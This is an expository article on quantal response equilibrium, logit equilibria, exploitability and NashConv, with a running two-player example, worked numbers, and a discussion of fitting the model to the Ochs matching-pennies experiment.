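# Quantal response equilibria, entropy regularisation and regularised exploitability

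## Games, best responses and the gain from deviating

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what the others do. Its central concept is Nash equilibrium, in which every player does as well as possible given the others' choices. In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced a noisy version called quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones and expect everyone else to do the same.

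The logit equilibria of a game, a common version of quantal response equilibria, are exactly the Nash equilibria of a modified game in which each player also receives a bonus that grows with the randomness of their own play. Tools for studying Nash equilibria therefore apply to logit equilibria too. The main one is the gain from deviating, which is the most a player could add to their payoff by changing strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. This gain is zero for every player at a Nash equilibrium, and elsewhere its size is the standard measure of how good an approximate equilibrium is.

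### Finite games and mixed strategies

A finite game in normal form consists of a list of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a table of each player's payoff for every combination of actions. The players move at the same time. The running example has two players, Row and Column. Row picks U or D, Column picks L or R, and each cell of the table shows Row's payoff and then Column's.

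| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0.25, 0 |

Row gets a positive payoff at (U,L) and (D,R), and the payoff at (U,L) is four times as large. Column gets 1 at (U,R) and (D,L).

Players may randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's actions, written x_k for player k. A pure strategy is a mixed strategy that puts probability 1 on a single action. A strategy profile x lists one strategy for each player. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) treated mixed strategies as points of a simplex, a triangle or its counterpart in other dimensions, with the pure strategies at the corners. With two actions the simplex is a line segment, so one number specifies a strategy. Let p be the probability of U and q the probability of L.

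A player's expected payoff, u_k(x), averages the table with the probabilities of the cells as weights. For Row it is

u_Row = pq + 0.25(1 − p)(1 − q),

and for Column it is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Hold q fixed, and Row's formula is a straight line in p, from 0.25(1 − q), which is what D pays, to q, which is what U pays. The same holds in any finite game with any number of players. As long as the others keep their strategies, a player's expected payoff is linear in the player's own. It is not linear in all the strategies together, because they multiply one another, as in the term pq.

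### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others play. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so some pure strategy is always a best response. A mixed strategy can also be a best response, but only if every action it uses is one.

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. To test a profile, it is enough to compare each player's payoff with what that player would earn from each single action. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. The theorem fails if they can use only pure strategies, as the running example shows. From (U,L), Column prefers to move to R, then Row to D, then Column to L, and then Row back to U.

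In the mixed equilibrium, each player is indifferent between their two actions. Row's expected payoff is q from U and 0.25(1 − q) from D, and these are equal at q = 0.2. Column's is 1 − p from L and p from R, and these are equal at p = 0.5. No other equilibrium exists. If q were above 0.2, Row would play U for certain and Column would respond with R, making q 0. If q were below 0.2, Row would play D for certain and Column would respond with L, making q 1. So q must be 0.2, and Column will mix only if p is 0.5. Row's expected payoff is then 0.2 and Column's is 0.5. Because each player's probabilities are set to make the other indifferent, Row's payoff at (D,R) affects how often Column plays L but not how often Row plays U.

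Exact Nash equilibria are hard to compute in large games. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games*, review proofs that the problem is PPAD-hard even with two players, which is why few researchers expect a polynomial-time algorithm. Much work therefore aims for an ε-Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone.

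### Exploitability and NashConv

Write the gain of player k at profile x as

ε_k(x) = max over z of u_k(z, x_−k) − u_k(x),

where x_−k stands for the strategies of everyone but k, and z ranges over k's mixed strategies. The gain is never negative, because z may be the current strategy. Exploitability is the largest of these gains, so x is an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when its exploitability is at most ε. NashConv is their sum. Both are zero at Nash equilibria and nowhere else.

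Under uniform play, p = q = 0.5, Row would get 0.5 from U and 0.125 from D, so mixing them equally gives Row the average, 0.3125. Row could gain 0.1875 by switching to U. Column gets 0.5 from either action and cannot gain by switching, so exploitability and NashConv are both 0.1875. At p = q = 0.6, Row could gain 0.2 by switching to U and Column could gain 0.12 by switching to R, so exploitability is 0.2 and NashConv is 0.32. With n players, NashConv always lies between exploitability and n times exploitability, since the largest gain is one of its n terms and none of the others exceeds it.

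NashConv goes back to *Note on non-cooperative convex game* (Nikaidô and Isoda, 1955), and many authors call it the Nikaido-Isoda function. Strictly, that function takes two profiles, x and y, and sums each player k's gain from moving from x_k to y_k while the others stay at x. NashConv is its largest value over all y. Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian (2025) distinguish the two in *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty* and warn against reading the maximum as the players' total gain if all of them deviated at once. At p = q = 0.6, if Row switched to U and Column to R, they would reach (U,R). Column's payoff would rise from 0.48 to 1 and Row's would fall from 0.4 to 0, so the total would grow by 0.12 rather than by the 0.32 that NashConv gives.

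Researchers use the names interchangeably. Exploitability began as a term for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's win is the other's loss. Ganzfried recounts in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) that it originally measured a single strategy, as the value of the game minus the payoff that the strategy secures against its worst opponent. Ganzfried extends the term to many players as the maximum gain, as do Gemp, Marris and Piliouras in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023). Goktas and Greenwald use it for the sum of the players' gains in *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* (2022). Li and colleagues' survey also uses it for the sum, as does *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*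 (2022) for zero-sum games.

Other papers choose the name according to the number of players. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls the sum NashConv and notes that it is called exploitability when there are two players. *Preference-CFR* (2024) likewise uses the name NashConv only for games with more than two players. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for learning in games, defines exploitability as the sum divided by the number of players, for two-player games whose payoffs add up to a constant.

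| Quantity | Value at p = q = 0.6 | Who calls it exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain (the definition above) | 0.20 | Ganzfried; Gemp and colleagues |
| Sum of gains (NashConv) | 0.32 | Li and colleagues; Goktas and Greenwald |
| Mean gain | 0.16 | *OpenSpiel*, for constant-sum games |

Anyone comparing published numbers has to convert them to the same measure first. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a replication of earlier experiments, uses the mean gain throughout because the original papers might report either exploitability or NashConv. The sum of the players' gains can be up to twice the largest gain in a two-player game and up to ten times the largest in a ten-player game.

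### Jumps and kinks

Every version is awkward to minimise, partly because the best response can change abruptly. Row's best response is to play D for certain when q is below 0.2 and U for certain when q is above 0.2; at exactly 0.2, every strategy is a best response. Moving q from 0.199 to 0.201 therefore switches Row's best response from D to U, although the better action beats the worse by only 0.00125 at either point.

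The payoff from best responding is continuous at the crossing, because the two actions have equal payoffs there, but its slope jumps. With p held at 0.5, Column has nothing to gain from deviating, so exploitability equals Row's gain, 0.625 × |q − 0.2|. The graph is a V with its point at the equilibrium. The gradient is undefined at that point, and the slope on either side has a constant size of 0.625, so it does not show when the minimum is near.

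Taking the maximum over players adds further kinks. With q = 0.5, as p rises from 0.5, Row's gain falls as 0.375(1 − p) and Column's grows as p − 0.5. They cross at p = 7/11, about 0.64, where exploitability stops falling and starts to rise. NashConv, the sum of the gains, has no kink there. Ganzfried minimises the sum for this reason, but still judges the results by the maximum. In a test on five-card, three-player Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with one round of betting, minimising the sum brought exploitability down to 0.0016, compared with 0.0236 from minimising exploitability itself.

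Exploitability is also not convex. It is 0.15 at p = q = 0.4 and 0.2 at p = q = 0.6, an average of 0.175. At the midpoint, uniform play, it is 0.1875, which is above that average. A method that only makes changes that reduce exploitability may therefore stop at a point that is not an equilibrium.

### Entropy, divergence and concavity

The jump would vanish if players shifted their choices gradually as payoffs changed. One way to bring that about is to reward spread-out strategies, and the usual measure of spread is Shannon entropy,

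S(x_k) = −Σ x_ki ln x_ki,

where the sum runs over player k's actions and 0 ln 0 counts as 0. A pure strategy has entropy 0. The uniform strategy over m actions has the most, ln m. With two actions that ceiling is ln 2, about 0.693, and Column's equilibrium strategy, (0.2, 0.8), has entropy 0.500.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same actions:

KL(x‖y) = Σ x_i ln(x_i / y_i).

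KL divergence is zero when x and y are equal, positive otherwise, and infinite if x uses an action that y never plays. When y is uniform, it equals the maximum possible entropy, which is ln 2 for two actions, minus the entropy of x. For x = (0.2, 0.8) and y = (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.193. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.223, so KL divergence is not symmetric and is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

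A function f is concave if its graph lies on or below each of its tangents, that is, if f(z) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(z − x) for all x and z. Entropy is concave. For example, the tangent to Column's entropy at q = 0.2 has slope ln 4, about 1.386. At q = 0.5 this tangent reaches 0.916, while the entropy itself peaks at 0.693. A player's expected payoff in a finite game is linear in that player's strategy, so it equals its tangents and is therefore concave too, as Gemp and colleagues point out.

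When a payoff is concave, its slope at a point limits how much a player can gain by moving away from that point. At uniform play, Row's payoff rises by 0.375 per unit of p, and p can increase by at most 0.5, so Row can gain at most 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.1875. Row achieves this gain by moving to p = 1 because the payoff is linear.

### Distance and units

Lanctot and colleagues remark that one can interpret NashConv "as a distance from a Nash equilibrium". A value of zero does mean that the profile is an equilibrium, but positive values are only a loose guide to distance. If Column stays at q = 0.2 and Row moves 0.1 from the only equilibrium, exploitability is 0.04 at p = 0.6 but four times as large, 0.16, at p = 0.4, because Column mostly plays R and so loses more when L is the better action. In other games, an ε-equilibrium may have no exact equilibrium near it, according to *A Continuation Method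 for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011), so finding an ε-equilibrium may not help to find an exact one.

Payoffs can be just as far apart. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a two-player game whose unique equilibrium is (A,C), but in which (B,D), with very different rewards, is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 1. One game that fits this description gives both players 100 at (A,C), both 0 at (A,D), 1 to the first player and 2 to the second at (B,C), and both 1 at (B,D). At (B,D), the first player would lose by switching to A, and the second would gain only 1 by switching to C. Both players get 99 less than at the equilibrium, but neither can make up the difference by deviating alone.

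Whether an ε of 1 is small depends on the payoff scale, and in that game it is a hundredth of the payoff range. Multiplying every payoff in the running example by 100 leaves the equilibrium unchanged but raises the exploitability of uniform play from 0.1875 to 18.75. Li and colleagues, like Gemp and colleagues, therefore require payoffs between 0 and 1, which the running example already satisfies. On that scale, the best guarantee in Li and colleagues' survey for a polynomial-time algorithm on two-player games is an ε just above 1/3. Uniform play does better than that in the running example without any computation, but the guarantee has to hold in every game.

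Rescaling only one player's payoffs does not change the equilibrium, because the definition compares each player's payoffs only with that same player's other payoffs. Nash, writing about cooperative games in the same paper, thought it needlessly restrictive to assume that different players' payoffs are comparable. Exploitability and NashConv do compare them, exploitability by taking the largest gain and NashConv by adding the gains, so rescaling one player's payoffs does more than change the unit in which these measures are expressed. At p = q = 0.6, Row has the larger gain, 0.2 against Column's 0.12. If Column's payoffs are counted in units half the size, Column's gain becomes 0.24 and sets the exploitability, though neither player's situation has changed.

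## Quantal response equilibrium as a fixed point of noisy choice

A best response ignores the size of the payoff difference between actions, so Row's jumps at q = 0.2 in the running example. By contrast, people judging which of two lights is brighter seldom err when the difference is large and come close to guessing when it is small, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) recall in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) applied statistical models of such choices to games, replacing brightness with expected payoff. In a game, however, an action's expected payoff depends on the other players' choices, which are also noisy.

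### From shocks to beliefs

The construction has four steps.

1. Take a belief about how everyone will play, in the form of a strategy profile x, and compute the expected payoff u_ki of every action i for every player k.
2. Add a random shock to each payoff, so that player k sees u_ki + τε_ki. The shocks average zero and are independent across players, and the temperature τ sets their size.
3. Let each player take the action with the highest perturbed payoff. Nobody else sees the shocks, so to the others player k's choice is random. Write P_ki for the probability that action i comes out on top.
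4. Require these probabilities to match the belief in step 1, so that x_ki = P_ki for every player and action.

The first three steps turn any profile into a profile of choice probabilities. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a fixed point of these steps, meaning a profile that they leave unchanged.

The shocks may stand for errors of perception, or for tastes that the payoff table leaves out, such as envy or altruism. Under the second reading, each player privately knows their own payoffs and maximises expected payoff without error, and the QRE is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of this larger game with private information.

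### The logit formula

The choice probabilities depend on the distribution of the shocks. The usual choice is the extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, with distribution function F(ε) = exp(−e^(−ε)). Its mean is about 0.577 rather than zero, but subtracting the mean from every shock does not change how the actions compare.

Drop the player's index. Action i wins if every other shock ε_j is below ε_i + (u_i − u_j)/τ. If the shocks are independent across actions, then for a given ε_i the probability of this is the product of F(ε_i + (u_i − u_j)/τ) over the other actions. Averaging over ε_i, whose density is e^(−ε) exp(−e^(−ε)), gives

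P_i = ∫ e^(−ε) exp(−S e^(−ε)) dε, with S = Σ_j exp((u_j − u_i)/τ),

where the sum includes j = i. The substitution t = e^(−ε) turns the integral into that of exp(−St) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Therefore

P_i = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ).

This is the logit formula, or softmax, and a QRE that satisfies it is a logit equilibrium. The choice probabilities depend only on differences in payoff, and an action whose payoff is τ higher than another's is e (about 2.7) times as likely. Economists usually write the formula with the precision λ = 1/τ. An entropy bonus leads to the same formula without any shocks, as a later section shows.

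In the running example, U pays Row 1.25q − 0.25 more than D, and L pays Column 1 − 2p more than R. A logit equilibrium solves

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(1.25q − 0.25)/τ)) and q = 1/(1 + exp(−(1 − 2p)/τ)).

Each probability appears in the formula for the other, so these formulas do not give explicit solutions. At τ = 1, if Row expects q = 0.5, Row plays U with probability 0.593. Column, expecting that, plays L with probability 0.454, and Row responds by playing U with probability 0.579. Repeating these steps, the probabilities soon converge to p = 0.5805 and q = 0.4598.

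Updating each player's reply in turn does not always converge. At τ = 0.05, one round makes a small error in p about 40 times as large. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, note that this kind of iteration converges at low precision but is not guaranteed to converge in general.

### Why an equilibrium exists

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a QRE exists, even where iteration fails. It states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has a fixed point. Strategy profiles form such a set, since each player's mixed strategies make up a simplex. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the profile because they are sums of payoffs weighted by products of probabilities. Choice probabilities vary continuously with expected payoffs, provided the shocks have a density, because a tiny change in payoffs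 then changes the chosen action for only a tiny fraction of shocks. The combined map is therefore continuous and has a fixed point, which is a QRE. Best responses jump, so this argument does not apply directly to them.

In the running example, Column's formula turns a value of p into a value of q, and Row's formula turns that q into a new p. The new p falls continuously as the original p rises and always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the two are equal at exactly one value. The game therefore has a single logit equilibrium at each positive temperature.

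### The two limits

As λ goes to 0, all the exponents in the logit formula go to 0 and play becomes uniform. As λ goes to infinity, the limit of any convergent sequence of logit equilibria is a Nash equilibrium. Let x* be the limit, and suppose that at x* a player's payoff from action i is lower than from action j by δ > 0. Payoffs are continuous, so far enough along the sequence the gap exceeds δ/2, and the probability of i is at most exp(−λδ/2) times that of j. This bound goes to 0, so i has probability 0 at x*. Only best responses therefore have positive probability at x*, as Nash equilibrium requires.

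Not every Nash equilibrium is a limit of logit equilibria as λ grows. Suppose two players each choose A or B and get 1 each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. But A never gives a lower payoff than B, so each player chooses A at least half the time in every logit equilibrium, and these equilibria cannot converge to (B,B). *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Solan and Solan that every Nash equilibrium is such a limit if the payoffs may also change by amounts that vanish as λ grows.

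Between the limits, a logit equilibrium can be far from any Nash equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers each claim a sum, both receive the lower claim, and the higher claimant pays a penalty to the other. Undercutting is always profitable, so the Nash equilibrium is the lowest possible claim. Yet, as Goeree and colleagues point out, for some parameters the logit equilibrium puts nearly all its probability near the highest claim. Noise in each player's choices reduces the other's expected loss from claiming high, which makes both more likely to do so.

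### The running game from uniform play to Nash

| τ | p (Row plays U) | q (Column plays L) | Lead of U over D for Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5805 | 0.4598 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.6149 | 0.3871 | 0.234 |
| 0.25 | 0.6115 | 0.2907 | 0.113 |
| 0.1 | 0.5632 | 0.2203 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.5338 | 0.2054 | 0.007 |
| limit 0 | 0.5000 | 0.2000 | 0 |

As τ falls, Column's q falls steadily from 0.5 to its Nash value, while Row's p rises from 0.5 to a peak of about 0.619 near τ = 0.37 and then returns to 0.5. Under uniform play, U is clearly better for Row while Column is indifferent, so Row is the first to move away from uniform play as the noise falls. Column responds by moving towards R, which reduces U's payoff advantage. Row's probability depends on that advantage divided by τ. At first τ shrinks proportionally faster than the advantage, so p rises; later the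 advantage shrinks faster, so p falls.

In the Nash equilibrium, p stays at 0.5 whatever Row's payoff at (D,R) is. If that payoff were 1 instead of 0.25, the logit equilibrium would be uniform play at every temperature. So p rises above 0.5 in the logit equilibrium entirely because of Row's own payoffs. Goeree and colleagues prove a general form of this own-payoff effect for a family of asymmetric matching pennies games like this one. Raising Row's payoff in one cell makes Row choose that cell's row more often and Column choose its column less often. Experiments also show this effect.

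### The principal branch

Plotted against λ, the logit equilibria of the running game form one curve from uniform play to the Nash equilibrium. Other games can have several curves, but in almost every game exactly one starts at uniform play with λ = 0. McKelvey and Palfrey named this curve the principal branch. It leads to a single Nash equilibrium, the limiting logit equilibrium, which gives a way to choose among Nash equilibria when there are several.

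A stag hunt shows how the selection works. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. Hunting hare is worth 3 regardless of what the other does, while hunting stag is worth 4 if both do it and 0 otherwise. The game has three Nash equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 0.75. Under uniform play, stag is worth 2 on average and hare is worth 3, so the principal branch moves towards hare and ends with both hunting it, although both would do better hunting stag.

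The other two Nash equilibria lie on a separate curve that exists only when the precision λ is above about 3.59. Below that value there is one logit equilibrium, and above it there are three. The two new equilibria start from a common point, where each hunter chooses stag with probability 0.925, and move apart towards 1 and 0.75 as λ increases. Bland and Turocy describe this as the general pattern, in which the number of logit equilibria is odd at almost every λ, and every curve other than the principal branch joins two Nash equilibria and turns back at some finite λ.

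Hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning that a hunter loses more by mistakenly leaving it (3) than by mistakenly leaving stag (1). *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (Turocy, 2005) shows that the principal branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in games with two players and two actions each. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) gives conditions under which the same selection holds for many kinds of noise besides logit.

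The principal branch can turn back towards lower λ for a stretch, so raising λ step by step may lose it. Programs such as the one from the Gambit Project therefore trace along the curve instead of steadily increasing λ. A game with only one Nash equilibrium can also have several logit equilibria. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations* finds several at finite precision in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

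### Regular QRE

Extreme-value shocks are one choice among many, but with no restriction on the shocks, the model can predict that people choose a worse option more often than a better one. Goeree and colleagues give an example with three options, whose payoffs are 1, 2 and 3, and independent normal shocks. The shock to the worst option has variance 10, and the other two shocks have variance 0.01. People choose the worst option whenever its shock exceeds about 2, which happens roughly a quarter of the time. They almost never choose the middle option, because its payoff plus shock almost never exceeds that of the best one.

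Goeree and colleagues therefore put conditions on the response function itself, the rule that turns a player's expected payoffs into choice probabilities. A regular QRE is a fixed point of response functions that satisfy four axioms:

- Interiority: every action has positive probability.
- Continuity: the probabilities are continuous and differentiable functions of the payoffs.
- Responsiveness: if the payoff of an action rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
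- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

The logit formula satisfies all four. So does any rule that comes from shocks whose joint density is positive everywhere and stays the same when the shocks are swapped between actions. In the example above, swapping the shocks changes their joint density because one action has much noisier shocks.

Even without a specific formula, the axioms rule out most profiles in the running game. Monotonicity requires p to be above 0.5 exactly when q is above 0.2, and q to be above 0.5 exactly when p is below 0.5. Apart from boundary cases, only profiles with p between 0.5 and 1 and q between 0.2 and 0.5 meet both conditions, and these make up 15 per cent of all profiles.

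Friedman and Mauersberger narrow this further by adding symmetry, meaning that both players use the same response function and that it depends only on payoff differences, not on the labels of the actions. With two actions each, the player whose actions differ more in payoff must choose the better action with higher probability than the other player does. In the running game this cuts the admissible share to about 4 per cent, leaving two triangles that meet at a single point, p = 8/13 and q = 5/13. The curve of logit equilibria must pass through that point. It does so at τ = 3/(13 ln 1.6), about 0.491, which makes this one of the few logit equilibria that can be written down exactly.

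Sandomirskiy and colleagues give a reason for going all the way to logit. They require that players who face several unrelated games at once be allowed to treat each separately. Consider a player with three separate choices, in which the better option pays x, y and x + y and the worse option pays nothing. Let r(x) be the probability of taking the better option when it pays x. Taking the better option in the first two choices and the worse one in the last earns x + y in total, and so does the reverse. If equal payoffs mean equal probabilities, these two combinations are equally likely. Write o(x) = r(x)/(1 − r(x)) for the odds of taking the better option. Setting the two probabilities equal and rearranging gives

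o(x + y) = o(x) · o(y).

The odds multiply, so the log-odds add. The only non-decreasing functions that add in this way multiply the payoff x by a constant λ, and log-odds of λx give the logit formula. The full theorem covers games and assumes that players never choose an action more often than one with a higher expected payoff, and that all players follow the same rule. Any solution concept that meets these requirements selects only Nash equilibria, or only logit equilibria with one fixed λ. Probit, which uses normal shocks, fails the separability requirement. The argument is strongest where payoffs add across unrelated games, and it does not determine the value of λ.

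### Payoff scale

The temperature τ has the same units as the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff in the running game by ten while keeping τ at 0.25 moves the logit equilibrium from (0.611, 0.291) to (0.517, 0.201), because the payoff differences become ten times as large relative to the noise. Raising τ to 2.5 as well restores the original equilibrium. Rescaling all payoffs therefore changes the λ attached to each point on the curve but not the curve itself, as Bland and Turocy prove.

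Rescaling only one player's payoffs moves the curve. With Column's payoffs multiplied by ten and τ = 0.25, the equilibrium is (0.516, 0.213). In the original game, p is about 0.55 when q is 0.213, so no single temperature produces this profile. The rescaling is equivalent to giving Column a tenth of Row's temperature. Using a common τ therefore involves comparing payoffs between players, which Nash equilibrium never requires.

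Another rule, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, avoids the problem of units by making choice probabilities proportional to payoffs raised to the power 1/μ. With μ = 1, the running game has the equilibrium p = 2/3, q = 1/3, and multiplying all payoffs by a positive number does not change it. However, payoffs must be positive, and adding a constant now matters, since adding 1 to every payoff moves the equilibrium to p = 0.567, q = 0.478. Additive shocks like those in McKelvey and Palfrey's construction cannot produce this rule, because they make choices depend only on payoff differences. Goeree and colleagues prefer Luce's rule for experiments in which stakes range from a few dollars to several hundred.

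### Games with several moves

When players move in turn, a player may have to allow for their own later mistakes as well as those of others. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, handle this by treating a player who moves at several points as a team of separate agents, one for each point. In the resulting equilibrium, called an agent QRE, every agent responds noisily to expected payoffs that include the noise in all later moves.

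The centipede game, as presented in Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018), shows how possible errors at a later move affect choices at an earlier one. Ann can take 4 and leave Bob 1, or pass. Bob can then take 8 and leave Ann 2, or pass. Suppose the game ends there, with 16 for Ann and 4 for Bob if both pass. If Bob maximised perfectly, he would take, so Ann should take at once. In the logit version at τ = 4, Bob passes by mistake 27 per cent of the time. Passing is then worth about 5.8 to Ann, more than the 4 she gets by taking, and she passes 61 per cent of the time. At τ = 1, Bob passes less than 2 per cent of the time, and Ann's rate drops to 15 per cent. McKelvey and Palfrey found that errors of this sort could account for passing that earlier work had attributed to altruism.

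Agent QRE also depends on how a decision is divided into steps. Suppose a person chooses among three options of equal value. If they choose in one step, each option has probability 1/3. If they first decide whether to take A, then choose between B and C, A has probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. Standard theory treats the two versions as the same game. McKelvey and Palfrey regard the difference as a prediction that matches some experiments on games that differ only in this way. As λ grows, logit agent QRE selects one sequential equilibrium in almost every game. In a sequential equilibrium, each move is optimal given the player's beliefs at that point, even at points that play never reaches.

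### Neighbouring concepts

An ε-Nash equilibrium also allows imperfect choices, but it requires only that no player can gain more than ε by deviating. At p = 0.48 and q = 0.2 in the running game, Row is indifferent and Column could gain just 0.032 by switching to L, so the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.032. It cannot be a regular QRE, because Column plays the worse action 80 per cent of the time. The logit equilibrium at τ = 0.25 is a looser approximation to Nash equilibrium, with an exploitability of 0.065, but both players favour their better action.

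Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection rules out fragile Nash equilibria. An equilibrium is perfect if each player's strategy remains a best response when the others make some suitable mistakes of vanishing probability. The probability of a mistake need not depend on how much payoff it loses. Suppose Row chooses U or D and Column chooses L or R. Column gets 1 from L and 0 from R, while Row gets 0 at (D,R) and 1 everywhere else. Any chance of R, however small, makes U strictly better for Row, so perfection requires Row to choose U with certainty. In the logit equilibrium, the probability of R shrinks like e^(−λ) as λ grows. Row's expected gain from choosing U over D equals that probability, so it tends to 0 even when multiplied by λ, and Row's probability of choosing U tends to 1/2. The limiting logit equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium that is not trembling-hand perfect.

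Level-k models drop the requirement that beliefs match behaviour. Level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players respond optimally to level 0, level-2 players to level 1, and so on. In the running game, level-1 Row plays U because U is better against random play. Level-2 Column expects this and plays R. When these two meet, Row plays U with certainty and gets 0, though Row would have got 0.25 from D. This cannot happen in a regular QRE, where no player chooses a worse action more often than a better one.

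In cognitive hierarchy models, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, usually with weights from a Poisson distribution. With a mean of 1.5 and ties split evenly, every Row player above level 0 in the running game chooses U, and the overall probability of U is 0.888. Raising Row's payoff at (D,R) from 0.25 to 0.3 leaves U the better choice at each of these levels, so the prediction does not change. In the logit equilibrium at τ = 0.25, however, p falls from 0.611 to about 0.601. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2009) obtains the cognitive hierarchy as a special case of a QRE model in which players underestimate how responsive others are to payoffs.

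M equilibrium keeps the requirement that players choose actions with higher payoffs more often, but it doesn't require their beliefs to be correct. Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, require only that a player's beliefs rank the actions in the same order as the true payoffs do. Suppose Row plays U with probability 0.7 while expecting q = 0.6, and Column plays L with probability 0.3 while expecting p = 0.9. Both beliefs are wrong, but each ranks the player's actions correctly, so the choices and beliefs fit an M equilibrium. They cannot form a QRE, because Row would have to expect q = 0.3 and Column p = 0.7.

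Goeree and Louis think that QRE requires too much of players' beliefs, even more than Nash equilibrium does. If D is better for Row and R for Column whatever the other does, perfect maximisers reach the Nash equilibrium with any beliefs. In a logit equilibrium of the same game, players who make mistakes must still know each other's exact error rates, which they could find only by solving equations numerically. Relaxing this requirement makes the predictions less precise. In the running game, M equilibrium allows the same region of choices as all the regular QRE together, whereas logit gives a single curve. *S Equilibrium* (2023) objects that such sets can be unrealistically large even in simple games.

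## How well quantal response equilibrium describes behaviour, and whether data can refute it

McKelvey and Palfrey tested their model on other economists' earlier experiments. One of these, which Jack Ochs published in 1995, used the running game with larger payoffs. Nash equilibrium predicts that Row plays U half the time and Column plays L a fifth of the time. In the experiment, Column played L much more often, and Row favoured U in most periods, as the logit model predicts.

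### The Ochs experiment

Sixteen people played the game for more than 50 rounds, always in the same role and against randomly chosen opponents. Ochs paid them in lottery tickets for a cash prize. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) explains that this method in theory makes players indifferent to risk. McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs into 1982 US cents, which amounts to multiplying every payoff in the running game by 1.1141. A precision of λ in their units therefore corresponds to τ = 1/(1.1141λ) in the running game.

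They estimated λ separately for each block of periods by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed choices most probable. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, recomputed the fits from the observed frequencies. The last column of the table uses a second method, described below.

| Periods | Observed p, q | Fitted p, q | λ | τ in the running game | λ by the payoff method |
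|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527, 0.366 | 0.616, 0.383 | 1.85 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 0.573, 0.393 | 0.610, 0.405 | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 0.610, 0.302 | 0.614, 0.301 | 3.31 | 0.27 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 0.455, 0.285 | 0.500, 0.200 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

The logit equilibrium fits the third block almost exactly. In the first block, it fits Column's choices closely but overstates how often Row plays U by 9 percentage points. *Quantal response equilibria*, a documentation page for the game theory program Gambit, gives it a log-likelihood of −174.8 for the first block, counting 128 choices in each role. On the same count, uniform random play has a log-likelihood of −177.4 and Nash equilibrium −182.2, so the logit equilibrium fits best of the three and Nash equilibrium worst.

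A model that could set both frequencies freely would have a log-likelihood of −172.6. Doubling the gap between this and the logit model's log-likelihood gives 4.3, and the likelihood-ratio test rejects the logit model at the 5 per cent level if the result exceeds 3.84. The test would therefore narrowly reject the model if all the choices were independent, but that is doubtful because each person made many of them. McKelvey and Palfrey printed log-likelihoods ten times as large as those Gambit obtains, so a test based on their figures would greatly overstate the evidence against the model.

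In the last block, U was better for Row and L was better for Column against the observed frequencies, yet both players chose the worse action more often. No logit equilibrium has this pattern, and the point on the logit curve that fits best is its Nash end, where λ is infinite. The infinite λ therefore does not mean that the players had learned to maximise. The block also covers only four periods, so the pattern may be due to chance.

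### Two ways to estimate λ

The usual way to estimate λ is to solve for the logit equilibrium at each candidate value and compare it with the data. Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu proposed a shortcut in 2005. It takes the observed frequencies as the players' beliefs, computes the expected payoff of each action once, and then finds the λ whose logit responses best match the choices. In the first block, Row's expected payoff is 0.231 higher from U than from D, and Column's is 0.060 higher from R than from L, in McKelvey and Palfrey's units. With these payoffs fixed, λ is the only unknown, and there is no equilibrium to solve for. Turocy puts the practical limit of the usual method at about 100 strategies in total, while the shortcut can handle much larger games.

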